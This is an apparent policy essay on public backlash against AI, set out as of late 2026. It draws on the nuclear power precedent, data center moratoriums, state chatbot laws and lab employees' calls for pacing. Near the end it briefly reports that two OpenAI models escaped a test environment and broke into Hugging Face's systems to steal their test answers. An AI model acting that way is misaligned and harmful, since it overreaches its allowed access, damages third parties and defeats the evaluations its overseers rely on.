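In response to the common worry that an ignorant public would demand the wrong rules, Grace argues that slowing something down takes little understanding. Bad rules often delay a whole industry unintentionally. But the choice of rules still matters. Opponents of nuclear power helped block safer reactors as well as dangerous ones, and when utilities built or ran fewer reactors, they burned more coal and gas.

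Makarin and colleagues tested both parts of this criticism. After Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, as utilities kept old plants running past their planned retirement. The predicted risk of an accident at each plant rose by roughly a quarter of its average level, though this prediction is based mostly on accidents smaller than meltdowns. But fewer plants also means fewer chances of an accident, so if utilities would otherwise have run at least a quarter more plants, total accident risk may not have risen. The evidence shows that opposition made individual plants more dangerous, but not that it made nuclear power as a whole more dangerous.

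The harm from air pollution is clearer. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They multiplied 389 missing reactors by about 816,000 years of life lost for each. They warn against taking the total literally, and it's probably much too high because it includes the whole slowdown, not just the part Chernobyl caused. But even a tenth of it would far exceed most estimates of the accident's own toll.

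Germany provides better evidence, because it closed working reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that utilities replaced the lost power mainly with coal and imports. The 2022 version estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because dirtier air killed people. The reduction in accident risk was worth far less by any reasonable estimate.

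Competitors can also influence a backlash. After Chernobyl, British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave many more speeches against nuclear power, but didn't talk more about health or clean air. In the United States, fossil fuel companies' donations became linked to votes against nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues can't show that the donations changed those votes, but the pattern suggests that the coal and oil industries saw an opportunity. An AI company could similarly support rules that hurt its rivals but don't restrict its own riskiest research.

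The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because old reactors are usually more dangerous than new ones, while old AI models are usually less capable of causing a catastrophe. A backlash that froze frontier development would therefore leave people using the less dangerous generation. The equivalent of switching to coal would be a careful developer stopping while a careless one took the lead, or laboratories keeping their best models secret to avoid protests. Opponents could also stop alignment researchers from using capable models, which would be the equivalent of blocking safer reactors. The biologists of 1974 avoided this mistake by postponing only the most dangerous experiments and using the pause to find safer ways to do them.

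## Whether opposition to data centers slows frontier AI

By December 2026, opponents of data centers had won almost every local vote on them, but their victories will probably delay frontier AI by weeks at most. Many of the bans cover single towns or villages, Texas lifted its statewide pause after a few months, and developers can often build elsewhere. The delay could be much longer if several big states stopped construction at the same time, which looked possible after the November elections.

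### What opponents had won by December 2026

New York was the first state to pause large new data centers. The legislature had passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own, issuing an executive order on July 14 (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). The order pauses new "hyperscale" centers, the very large kind that AI companies use, for up to a year while officials write rules to protect residents and the environment. It halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

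Texas has far more at stake. Its grid operator had an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026), more than five times the grid's record demand. In late 2025, Governor Greg Abbott wanted Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 he was running for reelection and facing angry communities, and he froze new grid connections for data centers until their developers reported their power use, water use, tax breaks and owners. On September 21 he also paused approval of data centers' environmental permits (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

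The Texas pause could delay about 300 large data centers but left out many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the September order, Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. The state's environmental agency replied that it was complying with the order and had suspended the stormwater permits its critics complained about, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*.

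Abbott lost the election, and two weeks later regulators were reviewing permits again. They had already approved a major permit for SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide data center moratorium, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (2026) reports that Seattle is the largest American city with a moratorium. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

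Voters added 17 full or partial bans on data centers and three six-month moratoriums in November. Councils and county boards also pass bans, so the national total is higher. That total is hard to determine because many bans are temporary and some cover only the largest centers.

Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote after the election that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had "struggled to advance", Cameron reports. The Texas pause and the Maine veto fit that description. Aliaga thinks the new resistance could still make projects slower and more expensive.

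### Why the ballot tallies differ

J.P. Morgan counts 40 local ballot measures out of 41 that went against data centers, while the law professor Aziz Huq (2026), in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, counts 46 out of 47. Both are right, because J.P. Morgan's count covers only November 3. Voters had decided six other measures earlier in the year and favored limits every time, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, and adding those six gives Huq's total. The earlier measures probably also explain why Huq mentions about 13 states, when the November measures were in ten.

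Huq describes all 46 results as rejections of new construction, which is too strong. The 40 results from November break down as follows, based on Bonatesta's list.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centers, or all but a few kinds | 17 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Refused to rezone land, approve a site or uphold a deal | 6 |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
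| Gave a non-binding opinion | 9 |

Nearly a quarter of the results therefore have no legal force. The tally also depends on what counts as a measure about data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the question itself is about them. Opponents' only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for several kinds of development. A stricter count might exclude Harwood and show opponents winning every vote.

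Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and several of its bans passed with more than 70% support, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Some Ohio towns were stopping a specific project, while others acted before anyone had proposed one, after seeing what had happened to their neighbors. These early bans don't remove any planned capacity, but they leave developers with fewer places to build.

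### What people object to

Most complaints are about living near a data center or paying for it. Hochul cited utility bills, water and noise when she signed her order (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) also reports complaints about secret deals and describes campaigns to recall the local officials involved.

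Tax breaks also make people angry. Ruddock cites an estimate that the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told her rural voters had noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers".

Local opposition is strong. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center in their area, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear plant, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*. In a University of Massachusetts poll that Huq links to, one in nine respondents supported building one in their own community.

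People are less hostile to data centers when the question isn't about their own neighborhood. In a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI laboratories, nearly half supported a temporary ban on construction, but outright opponents of data centers were not a majority. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the opponents live near one.

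People who live far from any data center also oppose them, and noise and water use can't explain why. According to Axios, data centers have become a stand-in for wider anger at a future with AI that many people don't want but expect to pay for. Some of that anger may well be about jobs or losing control of AI. But data centers can also raise power bills for customers far away, and many people distrust technology companies.

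Fear of catastrophic AI seems to play little part in the official decisions. Hochul's reasons and Abbott's audit were both about local costs and resources, and Abbott wrote that data centers "must pay their own way". A company can meet such demands without slowing its research. If a developer builds its own power plant, recycles its cooling water and gives up its tax break, it has answered most of the complaints, and a laboratory can still use the data center's chips to train a more dangerous model.

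### How a blocked site reaches the laboratories

A developer that loses a site can offer the community more money, keep negotiating, or move. According to an August Morgan Stanley report quoted in Fortune (2026), "capital alone no longer clears a site". The bank now advises investors to treat political backlash as a cost of building, like land or power.

Higher costs would probably slow AI the least. Suppose chips and other equipment make up 60% of the cost of an AI data center, and concessions to residents raise the rest by 10%. The whole project then costs 4% more, so a company with a fixed budget gets about 4% less compute. At the recent pace of growth, that sets it back about 11 days.

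Moving a project takes longer because the new site needs its own land, permits and grid connection, and the wait for a connection alone can last years. Investors don't seem very worried. They told Axios in *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) that companies can build or expand data centers in plenty of states. They may be right for now, but they are assuming that most states will stay open to them.

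Companies could also build abroad. OpenAI and its partners, for instance, have planned a very large site in the United Arab Emirates. Building abroad could be worse for safety than building in Ohio, because American officials would find it harder to inspect how a lab used its chips or to protect a model from theft. The United States would still have some control because it can restrict exports of advanced chips.

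The effect on models would also be delayed. A large data center often takes about two years to build once it has its permits, so many of the sites that residents blocked in 2026 would have opened in about 2028. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to be doing all of their companies' research by then. If they are right, losing those sites would come too late to slow the automation of research, though it could slow what happened afterwards.

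### What delaying a fifth of planned capacity would do

The share of planned capacity that opponents have delayed is hard to estimate. The research group Data Center Watch found that they stalled or defeated more than $150 billion of projects in 2025, according to *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*. That is about a sixth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on compute.

Neither figure gives a share. Some of the stalled projects will go ahead later, and developers often apply for several sites when they intend to build only one. Most of the 474 gigawatts requested in Texas will surely never be built. Blocking a site that a company was going to abandon anyway doesn't reduce the company's compute.

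Suppose opponents delay a fifth of each year's planned capacity by one year. Compute has been growing about 3.75-fold a year, so a company with 1 unit now would plan to add 2.75 units over the next year. With a fifth of that late, it adds 2.2 and ends the year with 3.2 units instead of 3.75. On the original schedule, it would have reached 3.2 units about six weeks earlier.

In the second year, the company again completes only four fifths of its planned additions, but it also finishes the 0.55 units left over from the first year. It ends with 12 units instead of the planned 14.1. That is 3.75 times the 3.2 units it had a year earlier, so growth is back to its old rate, and the company is still six weeks behind. A steady delay therefore sets the company back only once. To keep slowing AI down, opponents would have to delay a larger share of the additions every year, or delay them for longer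 each time.

| Share of planned capacity delayed by a year | Compute growth in the first year | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75-fold | None |
| 10% | 3.5-fold | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 3.2-fold | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 2.4-fold | 4 months |
| All | None | 1 year |

If capability keeps pace with compute, as in the model used earlier for a financial crash, frontier models would eventually arrive late by about the same amount. A six-week delay would lengthen a one-year alignment window by about 12% if it began after the window opened.

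The example assumes that new chips can't be used until new data centers are built. A company could instead replace older chips in its existing data centers, which would shorten the delay. But the largest training runs need enormous sites, and there are few of them. Blocking one could hurt a laboratory more than the site's share of national capacity suggests, unless the laboratory could spread the training over several smaller sites.

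A fifth is probably too high an estimate of what opponents achieved in 2026, because most of the bans are in small places and the Texas pause was short. It might be too low for 2027. Ruddock notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, like Hinojosa in Texas, have called for pauses on construction. Texas and Georgia are among the largest data center markets in the country, and each state that stops construction makes it harder for developers to build elsewhere instead.

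### Who would go short of compute

The calculation above also assumes that a laboratory spreads the shortage evenly over everything it does, which it might not. Suppose a laboratory expected to have 100 units of compute and planned to use 60 for customers, 35 for capability research and 5 for safety research (these shares are invented). Delaying a fifth of new capacity leaves it about 15 units short. If it protects capability research completely, customers and safety researchers each lose about 23% of their compute, and the next model isn't delayed.

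The most serious objection to blocking data centers as a way of making AI safer is that scarce compute could hurt safety research. There is some evidence for this. In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI's total supply was growing quickly at the time, so a real shortage could be worse for safety research.

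A compute shortage would also hurt safety researchers outside the laboratories, because they usually rent compute and the price would rise. A university group with a fixed grant would run fewer experiments, while a large laboratory could outbid it.

Chip shortages have also affected customers before. In February 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had run out of chips, and it released GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers first. But customers pay for much of the research, and a company losing money can't neglect them for long. If the laboratory in the example protected its customers and safety work instead, capability research would lose 43% of its compute, and the next model could be months late. OpenAI, with its large losses, might be under more pressure than Google to protect its customers this way.

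If customers do go short first, blocking data centers could also weaken the wider backlash. Businesses would adopt AI more slowly and replace fewer people, while AI labs kept automating their own research. Cameron describes an analysis by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public skepticism slow adoption and keep the effects on jobs manageable. That would be good for workers, but labs would be more likely to automate AI research before mass job loss gave the public a strong reason to demand a slowdown.

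### The case for blocking data centers anyway

Supporters can reply that this is the only public pressure so far that affects a physical input to frontier AI. A company can ignore a petition or change how its chatbot talks to children without changing its research plans, but it can't run chips without a data center to put them in. A laboratory might protect its capability research at first, but that gets harder as the shortage grows. In the example, customers and safety research together use 65 units, so a shortage of more than 65 would have to reduce capability research. The laboratory would probably cut capability research long before that, because it would be losing most of its revenue.

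The movement has also beaten wealthy companies. Ruddock reports that a network of political groups linked to Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, spent millions on the 2026 elections and achieved little. Few other campaigns against AI have a comparable record. People who have learned to win zoning votes could use those skills to campaign for pacing, though they might lose interest once their own town was safe.

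Blocking new data centers would not affect existing chips, and residents have no vote on how a laboratory uses those. Companies that had built early would gain an advantage, whether or not they were careful.

Developers couldn't escape a national moratorium by moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes national AI safeguards. The bill would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without similar safeguards, making it harder for companies to move abroad.

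The bill is much closer to pacing than a village ban is, because its supporters want protection from AI itself as well as from its effect on electricity costs. If the bill stopped all new capacity for a year, the table above implies a delay of about a year, or somewhat less if companies could finish projects already under construction.

Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. President Trump, who has ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers, could veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Axios suggests that local fights could still become national ones if a governor who had restricted data centers ran for president and had to explain why other Americans shouldn't have the same protection.

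## Why backlash against consumer AI products may miss frontier development

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but their complaints have mostly led to laws and lawsuits about what companies offer to the public. A company can bar teenagers from a chatbot and still use the model behind it, or a stronger one, to do research. Anger at consumer products therefore does little to slow frontier development, and some product restrictions could free up chips for research.

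### What worries people about AI

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 people. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans.

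Opinion had barely moved since February, when 63% of 5,119 adults gave the same answer in a Pew survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The questions weren't identical, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure and almost everybody in the AP-NORC poll picked a side. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 37% in 2021, but all of that increase had happened by 2023. Negative views in YouGov's polls rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Concern is clearly widespread, but it may not still be growing.

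Which AI harms come first in a poll depends partly on the list pollsters offer. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which covered 13 areas, people expected AI to do the most damage to personal privacy, then to children's safety online, then to jobs. In *Proceed with Caution*, Whittaker (2026) describes a July poll of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centrist think tank. The voters worried most about children falling victim to online predators, and the pace of AI development came in the bottom half of the list.

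People care about frontier AI when pollsters ask about it directly. About eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. In the Third Way poll, 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful models and 83% supported them for chatbots that children use, but strong support was lower for the standards on powerful models (58%) than for those on children's chatbots (70%).

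Many people have several of these fears at once. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) said he worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job, and then brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*.

AI's importance at elections depends heavily on the wording. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in October, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, against 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Respondents could name several issues. When they can name only one, AI almost disappears:

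- In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called it the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3% put it second.
- In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts wanted Congress to make it the top priority.
- In July, Pew asked registered voters, without offering a list, which issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. AI didn't reach the 4% needed to appear in the results that Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, published.

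A legislator can therefore ignore frontier AI without losing many votes. A bill to protect children from chatbots is much easier to support, because voters feel strongly about the issue and few people will argue against the bill.

### What the complaints have produced

American states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 for 2025. Of these, 67 concern deepfakes, and only 28 put specific obligations on private companies that build or use AI.

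Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, were the most active subject in 2026, with 14 new laws by July. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025. California's, SB 243, does the following, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025):

- The operator must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.
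- It must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.
- If it is talking to a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content.

The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. A company could comply by adding a few notices, a filter and a crisis hotline number. California went further in September 2026 with child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

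Lawsuits have changed products too. The mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company in 2024. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025 and agreed to settle the suit two months later. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide in August 2025, and it added parental controls the next month. OpenAI didn't have to stop developing frontier models, which Character.AI doesn't develop.

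Laws on sexual deepfakes mostly punish the people who make or share them. Some also apply to websites and apps. Texas, for example, gives them 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request, and a federal law from May 2025 gives platforms 48 hours.

An Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy and forbids them to let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. States passed at least six laws in the first half of 2026 restricting how health insurers use AI. Epstein Becker Green's *AI legislation 2026 legislative wrap up* (2026) warns businesses that under most state laws, the company using an AI tool is responsible for complying, even if someone else built it. Hiring rules similarly give employers reasons to test their software for bias or go back to reading applications, but require little of the lab that trained the underlying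 model.

Copyright comes closest to affecting how companies train models, because it concerns the data they train on. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, and it kept its models. The payment was one of the largest in copyright history, but equals only about eight days of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

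Boycotts can hurt one company without hurting the industry. In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because of political donations by OpenAI's president. The campaign grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Many boycotters had apparently switched from one frontier developer to another.

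### How many laws affect frontier development

Three of the 268 laws in Brennen's count, about 1%, deal specifically with frontier developers. California and New York require safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, and Connecticut protects employees of these developers who report wrongdoing. Illinois legislators had passed another frontier bill by July, which would be the fourth such law if enacted.

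California's frontier law is unusual in covering models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But developers do these assessments themselves, and none of the three laws limits how capable a model they can train.

A more generous count would add laws that shape how companies train models to behave. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes a Tennessee bill that would have made it a felony to train AI to provide emotional support, among other things, and let courts order companies to retrain or shut down the models. Engine, which lobbies for startups, called it the most aggressive line any legislature had drawn. The state enacted a study of chatbots instead. Because even the original bill was about how a model treats people,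 a company could have obeyed it while training a far more capable model to write code and run experiments.

### Why a company can withdraw a product and keep the model

Development means making a more capable model, and deployment means putting it to use. A company usually trains a model, tests it and gives it to its own staff before building products on it. Consumer rules mostly affect the products, so they can change what a teenager sees without changing the model's abilities or how the company's researchers use it.

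| Restriction | What the company has to stop | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No companion chatbots for minors | Open-ended chat with teenagers | Sell the model to adults and use it for research |
| No AI therapy | Offering therapy in that state | Almost everything else |
| Copyright settlement | Keeping pirated books | Keep its trained models and buy more books |
| Government hold on a model's release | Selling the model, for now | Use it to develop the next one |
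| Limit on development | Training or using models beyond some level of capability | Sell and study less capable models |

Even restrictions aimed at the most capable models can leave this gap. Brennen notes that the Trump administration has restricted or delayed the release of some frontier models on national-security grounds. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals and foreign governments may be a very good reason to do this. But if the greatest danger is AI automating the research that produces its successor, restricting release doesn't prevent it, because the developer can still use the model internally.

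### What product restrictions do to research

A restriction could slow research by reducing revenue. Suppose new rules cost OpenAI 5% of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, that would have been $500 million, or about 2.4% of what the company spent. If it cut its compute by 2.4%, it would fall about a week behind at the recent pace of growth. The damage would be greater if investors concluded from the rules that AI would never be very profitable, because OpenAI depends on their money. A few rules about teenagers and deepfakes are unlikely to lead them to that conclusion.

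The company could also reassign the product's chips to research. Suppose a company uses half its chips for customers and half for research, then withdraws a feature that used a tenth of the customer chips. Research then gets 10% more compute, equal to almost four weeks of growth. With these invented numbers, the restriction speeds up research overall. This outcome is most likely with a free feature, which uses a lot of chips and earns little.

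Consumer products compete with other uses of compute. When OpenAI released a popular image generator in March 2025, Sam Altman said demand was melting its chips, and the company limited how many images people could make. A year later it announced it was closing Sora, a video app that had raised fears about deepfakes and needed a great deal of compute. The cost probably mattered more to OpenAI than the complaints, but the closure still freed chips for other work.

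Product restrictions could also leave the public knowing less about what AI can do. Journalists and independent researchers learn a lot by using new models, but they can't use models that stay inside a company. If laboratories released fewer models to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, outsiders might not notice that the alignment window was closing. California officials would get some information from the required summaries, but would have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

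It's harder to predict how less contact with AI would affect public opinion. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so the difference doesn't prove that using AI improves people's opinion of it. Using AI also doesn't seem to make people oppose regulation. Only 3% of daily users in the Third Way poll thought AI needed no regulation.

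### Whether slower adoption would calm the public

Cameron reports that Dabla-Norris and Korinek contrast their scenario of slow adoption and manageable job effects with a "runaway scenario" of widespread displacement. Consumer rules are one thing that would slow adoption. A hospital that must have a doctor check every AI decision will replace fewer doctors, and an insurer that can't deny claims by algorithm will keep more of its reviewers.

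Slower displacement could also weaken a mass movement against AI, because the losses would be harder to notice. Suppose AI eventually eliminates five million American jobs. If this takes a year, about 417,000 jobs disappear each month, and people would notice. If friction spreads the losses over five years, about 83,000 disappear each month, which is too few for the monthly payroll survey to detect reliably. That would undermine Sterri and Skjelbred's labor-led ban, which depends on rapid losses. Rules for hospitals and insurers don't apply to AI research, so friction could delay the backlash more than it delays the danger.

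Pressure for stronger rules probably wouldn't disappear, though. Most people wanted AI to slow down in 2026 even though unemployment was low all year. Consumer laws haven't satisfied them. In the Annenberg surveys, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and this hardly changed between the spring and summer of 2026, while states were passing dozens of laws, though many respondents may not have heard of them. Friction would most likely leave a large majority mildly in favor of strict rules, but few people angry enough to make politicians pass them.

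### How consumer rules could lead to frontier rules

The case for optimism is that governments often start with visible harms and then trace their causes. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that this has happened with many technologies. As problems accumulate, the public demands action, and politicians who dismiss the concerns lose credibility.

American drug regulation is probably the best example of rules for consumer products expanding to cover research. A 1906 law mainly banned contaminated and falsely labeled medicines. In 1937, a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, a 1962 law gave the Food and Drug Administration much more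 control over experiments on people.

That took 56 years, which is far too long for AI. But each of the later laws passed within about a year of a disaster, partly because an agency already existed that could be given the new powers. A state office that had spent a few years enforcing chatbot rules could be similarly useful after an AI disaster, if it had hired people who understood the models. In July 2026, California legislators were considering a bill to require risk assessments of companion chatbots before release, which would give officials some practice judging a developer's evidence.

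Consumer cases can also set legal precedents. In the Character.AI lawsuit, a judge decided in May 2025 that the app could count as a product, so the company could be liable for defects in its design. A California law from 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Legislators probably had ordinary accidents in mind, but the law would also apply if a frontier model escaped its developer's control and hurt someone. A company that expected to pay for such harm would have a reason to be careful during development. Liability is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, however, because it can be enforced only if courts and companies survive.

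Coalitions built around consumer harms have protected frontier rules before. In 2025, Republican senators proposed a moratorium of up to ten years on state AI regulation. Child-safety groups and musicians worried about deepfakes helped defeat it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium might well have blocked California's frontier law, which passed later that year.

In other cases the progression stalled. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in Britain, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023, which gave the communications regulator Ofcom strong powers over online platforms. In 2026 the government moved to bring more AI chatbots under the law, but Britain still had no law on frontier development in December. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic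 discrimination in 2024, then delayed it and cut it back severely before it took full effect.

The record in American states is also mixed. California and New York were the first to pass both companion chatbot laws and frontier laws, which fits the idea that one kind of law helps the other pass, but both are also large Democratic states with many technology workers. In the first half of 2026, 14 states passed laws on companion or similar chatbots, while only Illinois legislators passed a full frontier bill. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found states moving away from broad AI laws towards separate bills for particular harms.

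Federal pressure may be part of the reason. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, but said the federal government should leave states free to regulate child safety and data centers. Brennen thinks this may have influenced what states passed. A legislator who wants to regulate AI can write a chatbot bill with little risk of a federal lawsuit, so the existing coalition has a reason to keep focusing on consumer harms.

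Campaigners could try to connect the backlash to frontier development by asking for frontier rules in return for something the industry wants. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. Opposition fell from 57% to 38% if the data center came with AI safety rules (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). A bargain like this could turn local anger into rules on how companies use their models. But it would also give the laboratories more compute, so it would extend the alignment window only if the rules slowed them down more than the extra compute sped them up.

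## How public anger could become a slowdown aimed at frontier AI

By December 2026, public anger had helped make slowing frontier AI a respectable idea in Washington, but no country had adopted a rule that would slow it. Employees at AI labs had asked for the means to slow down, researchers had drafted rules, and members of Congress had introduced bills. Governments could still respond to the anger with cruder or weaker measures, or act too late for the rules to work.

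### From anger to a rule

People are angry about jobs, power bills, chatbots and much else, but none of these complaints specifies a rule for frontier laboratories. Anger mostly makes politicians want to act. To slow frontier AI, politicians also need insiders who will tell them what the laboratories are doing, and a policy that somebody has already drafted.

The forum post *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* describes three ways hostility to AI could slow unsafe development. First, people with leverage are freer to use it when the public is hostile to AI. In the early twentieth century, American journalists found that attacks on monopolies sold newspapers. Their articles made readers angrier, which helped Theodore Roosevelt break up the monopolies. Whistleblowers are also more likely to come forward if they expect the public to welcome them.

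Events in September 2026 fit this account fairly well. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears that AI could end humanity. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within about a week, members of both parties were promoting AI bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, and two House members promoted a bill to require a "kill switch". But the senators' letter cited the hacking of websites by AI agents, not job losses. Insiders' warnings and alarming incidents seem to have prompted the push, and public hostility seems to have made it safer for politicians to join.

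The second mechanism is lip service. Companies adopt the public's language to avoid trouble, as oil companies did with climate change, and critics can later hold them to it. Senator Bernie Sanders tried this in August, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted each company's promise to stop or delay development if it couldn't manage the danger, and told them to pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the letter and adds that OpenAI had just applied its "critical" risk threshold to a model called Astra and locked it down, but that Sam Altman still intended to release it soon. The promise apparently led to some precautions, but not to the long pause Sanders wanted.

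Third, public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, as when it helped save Obamacare from repeal. The post describes this as an advantage for safety, but it helps pacing less than it seems to. Voters can stop a data center in a single vote, while a rule on frontier research requires someone to set up audits, measurements and legal powers. Without a drafted policy, anger will probably produce more bans on data centers than limits on research.

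The post also warns that hostility can backfire, because companies might hide their work or use fear of China as an argument for racing. One reader worried that badly informed attacks on AI lead some people to favor faster progress. Many critics of AI would also have little reason to support pacing, because they believe that companies made up the danger as marketing.

### What laboratory employees asked for

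Employees of the leading AI companies published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous (list copied in akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*), and later passed 1,350. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

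The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. They argued that the world lacks these tools and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

The statement followed a security breach in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace that would still be much faster than today's.

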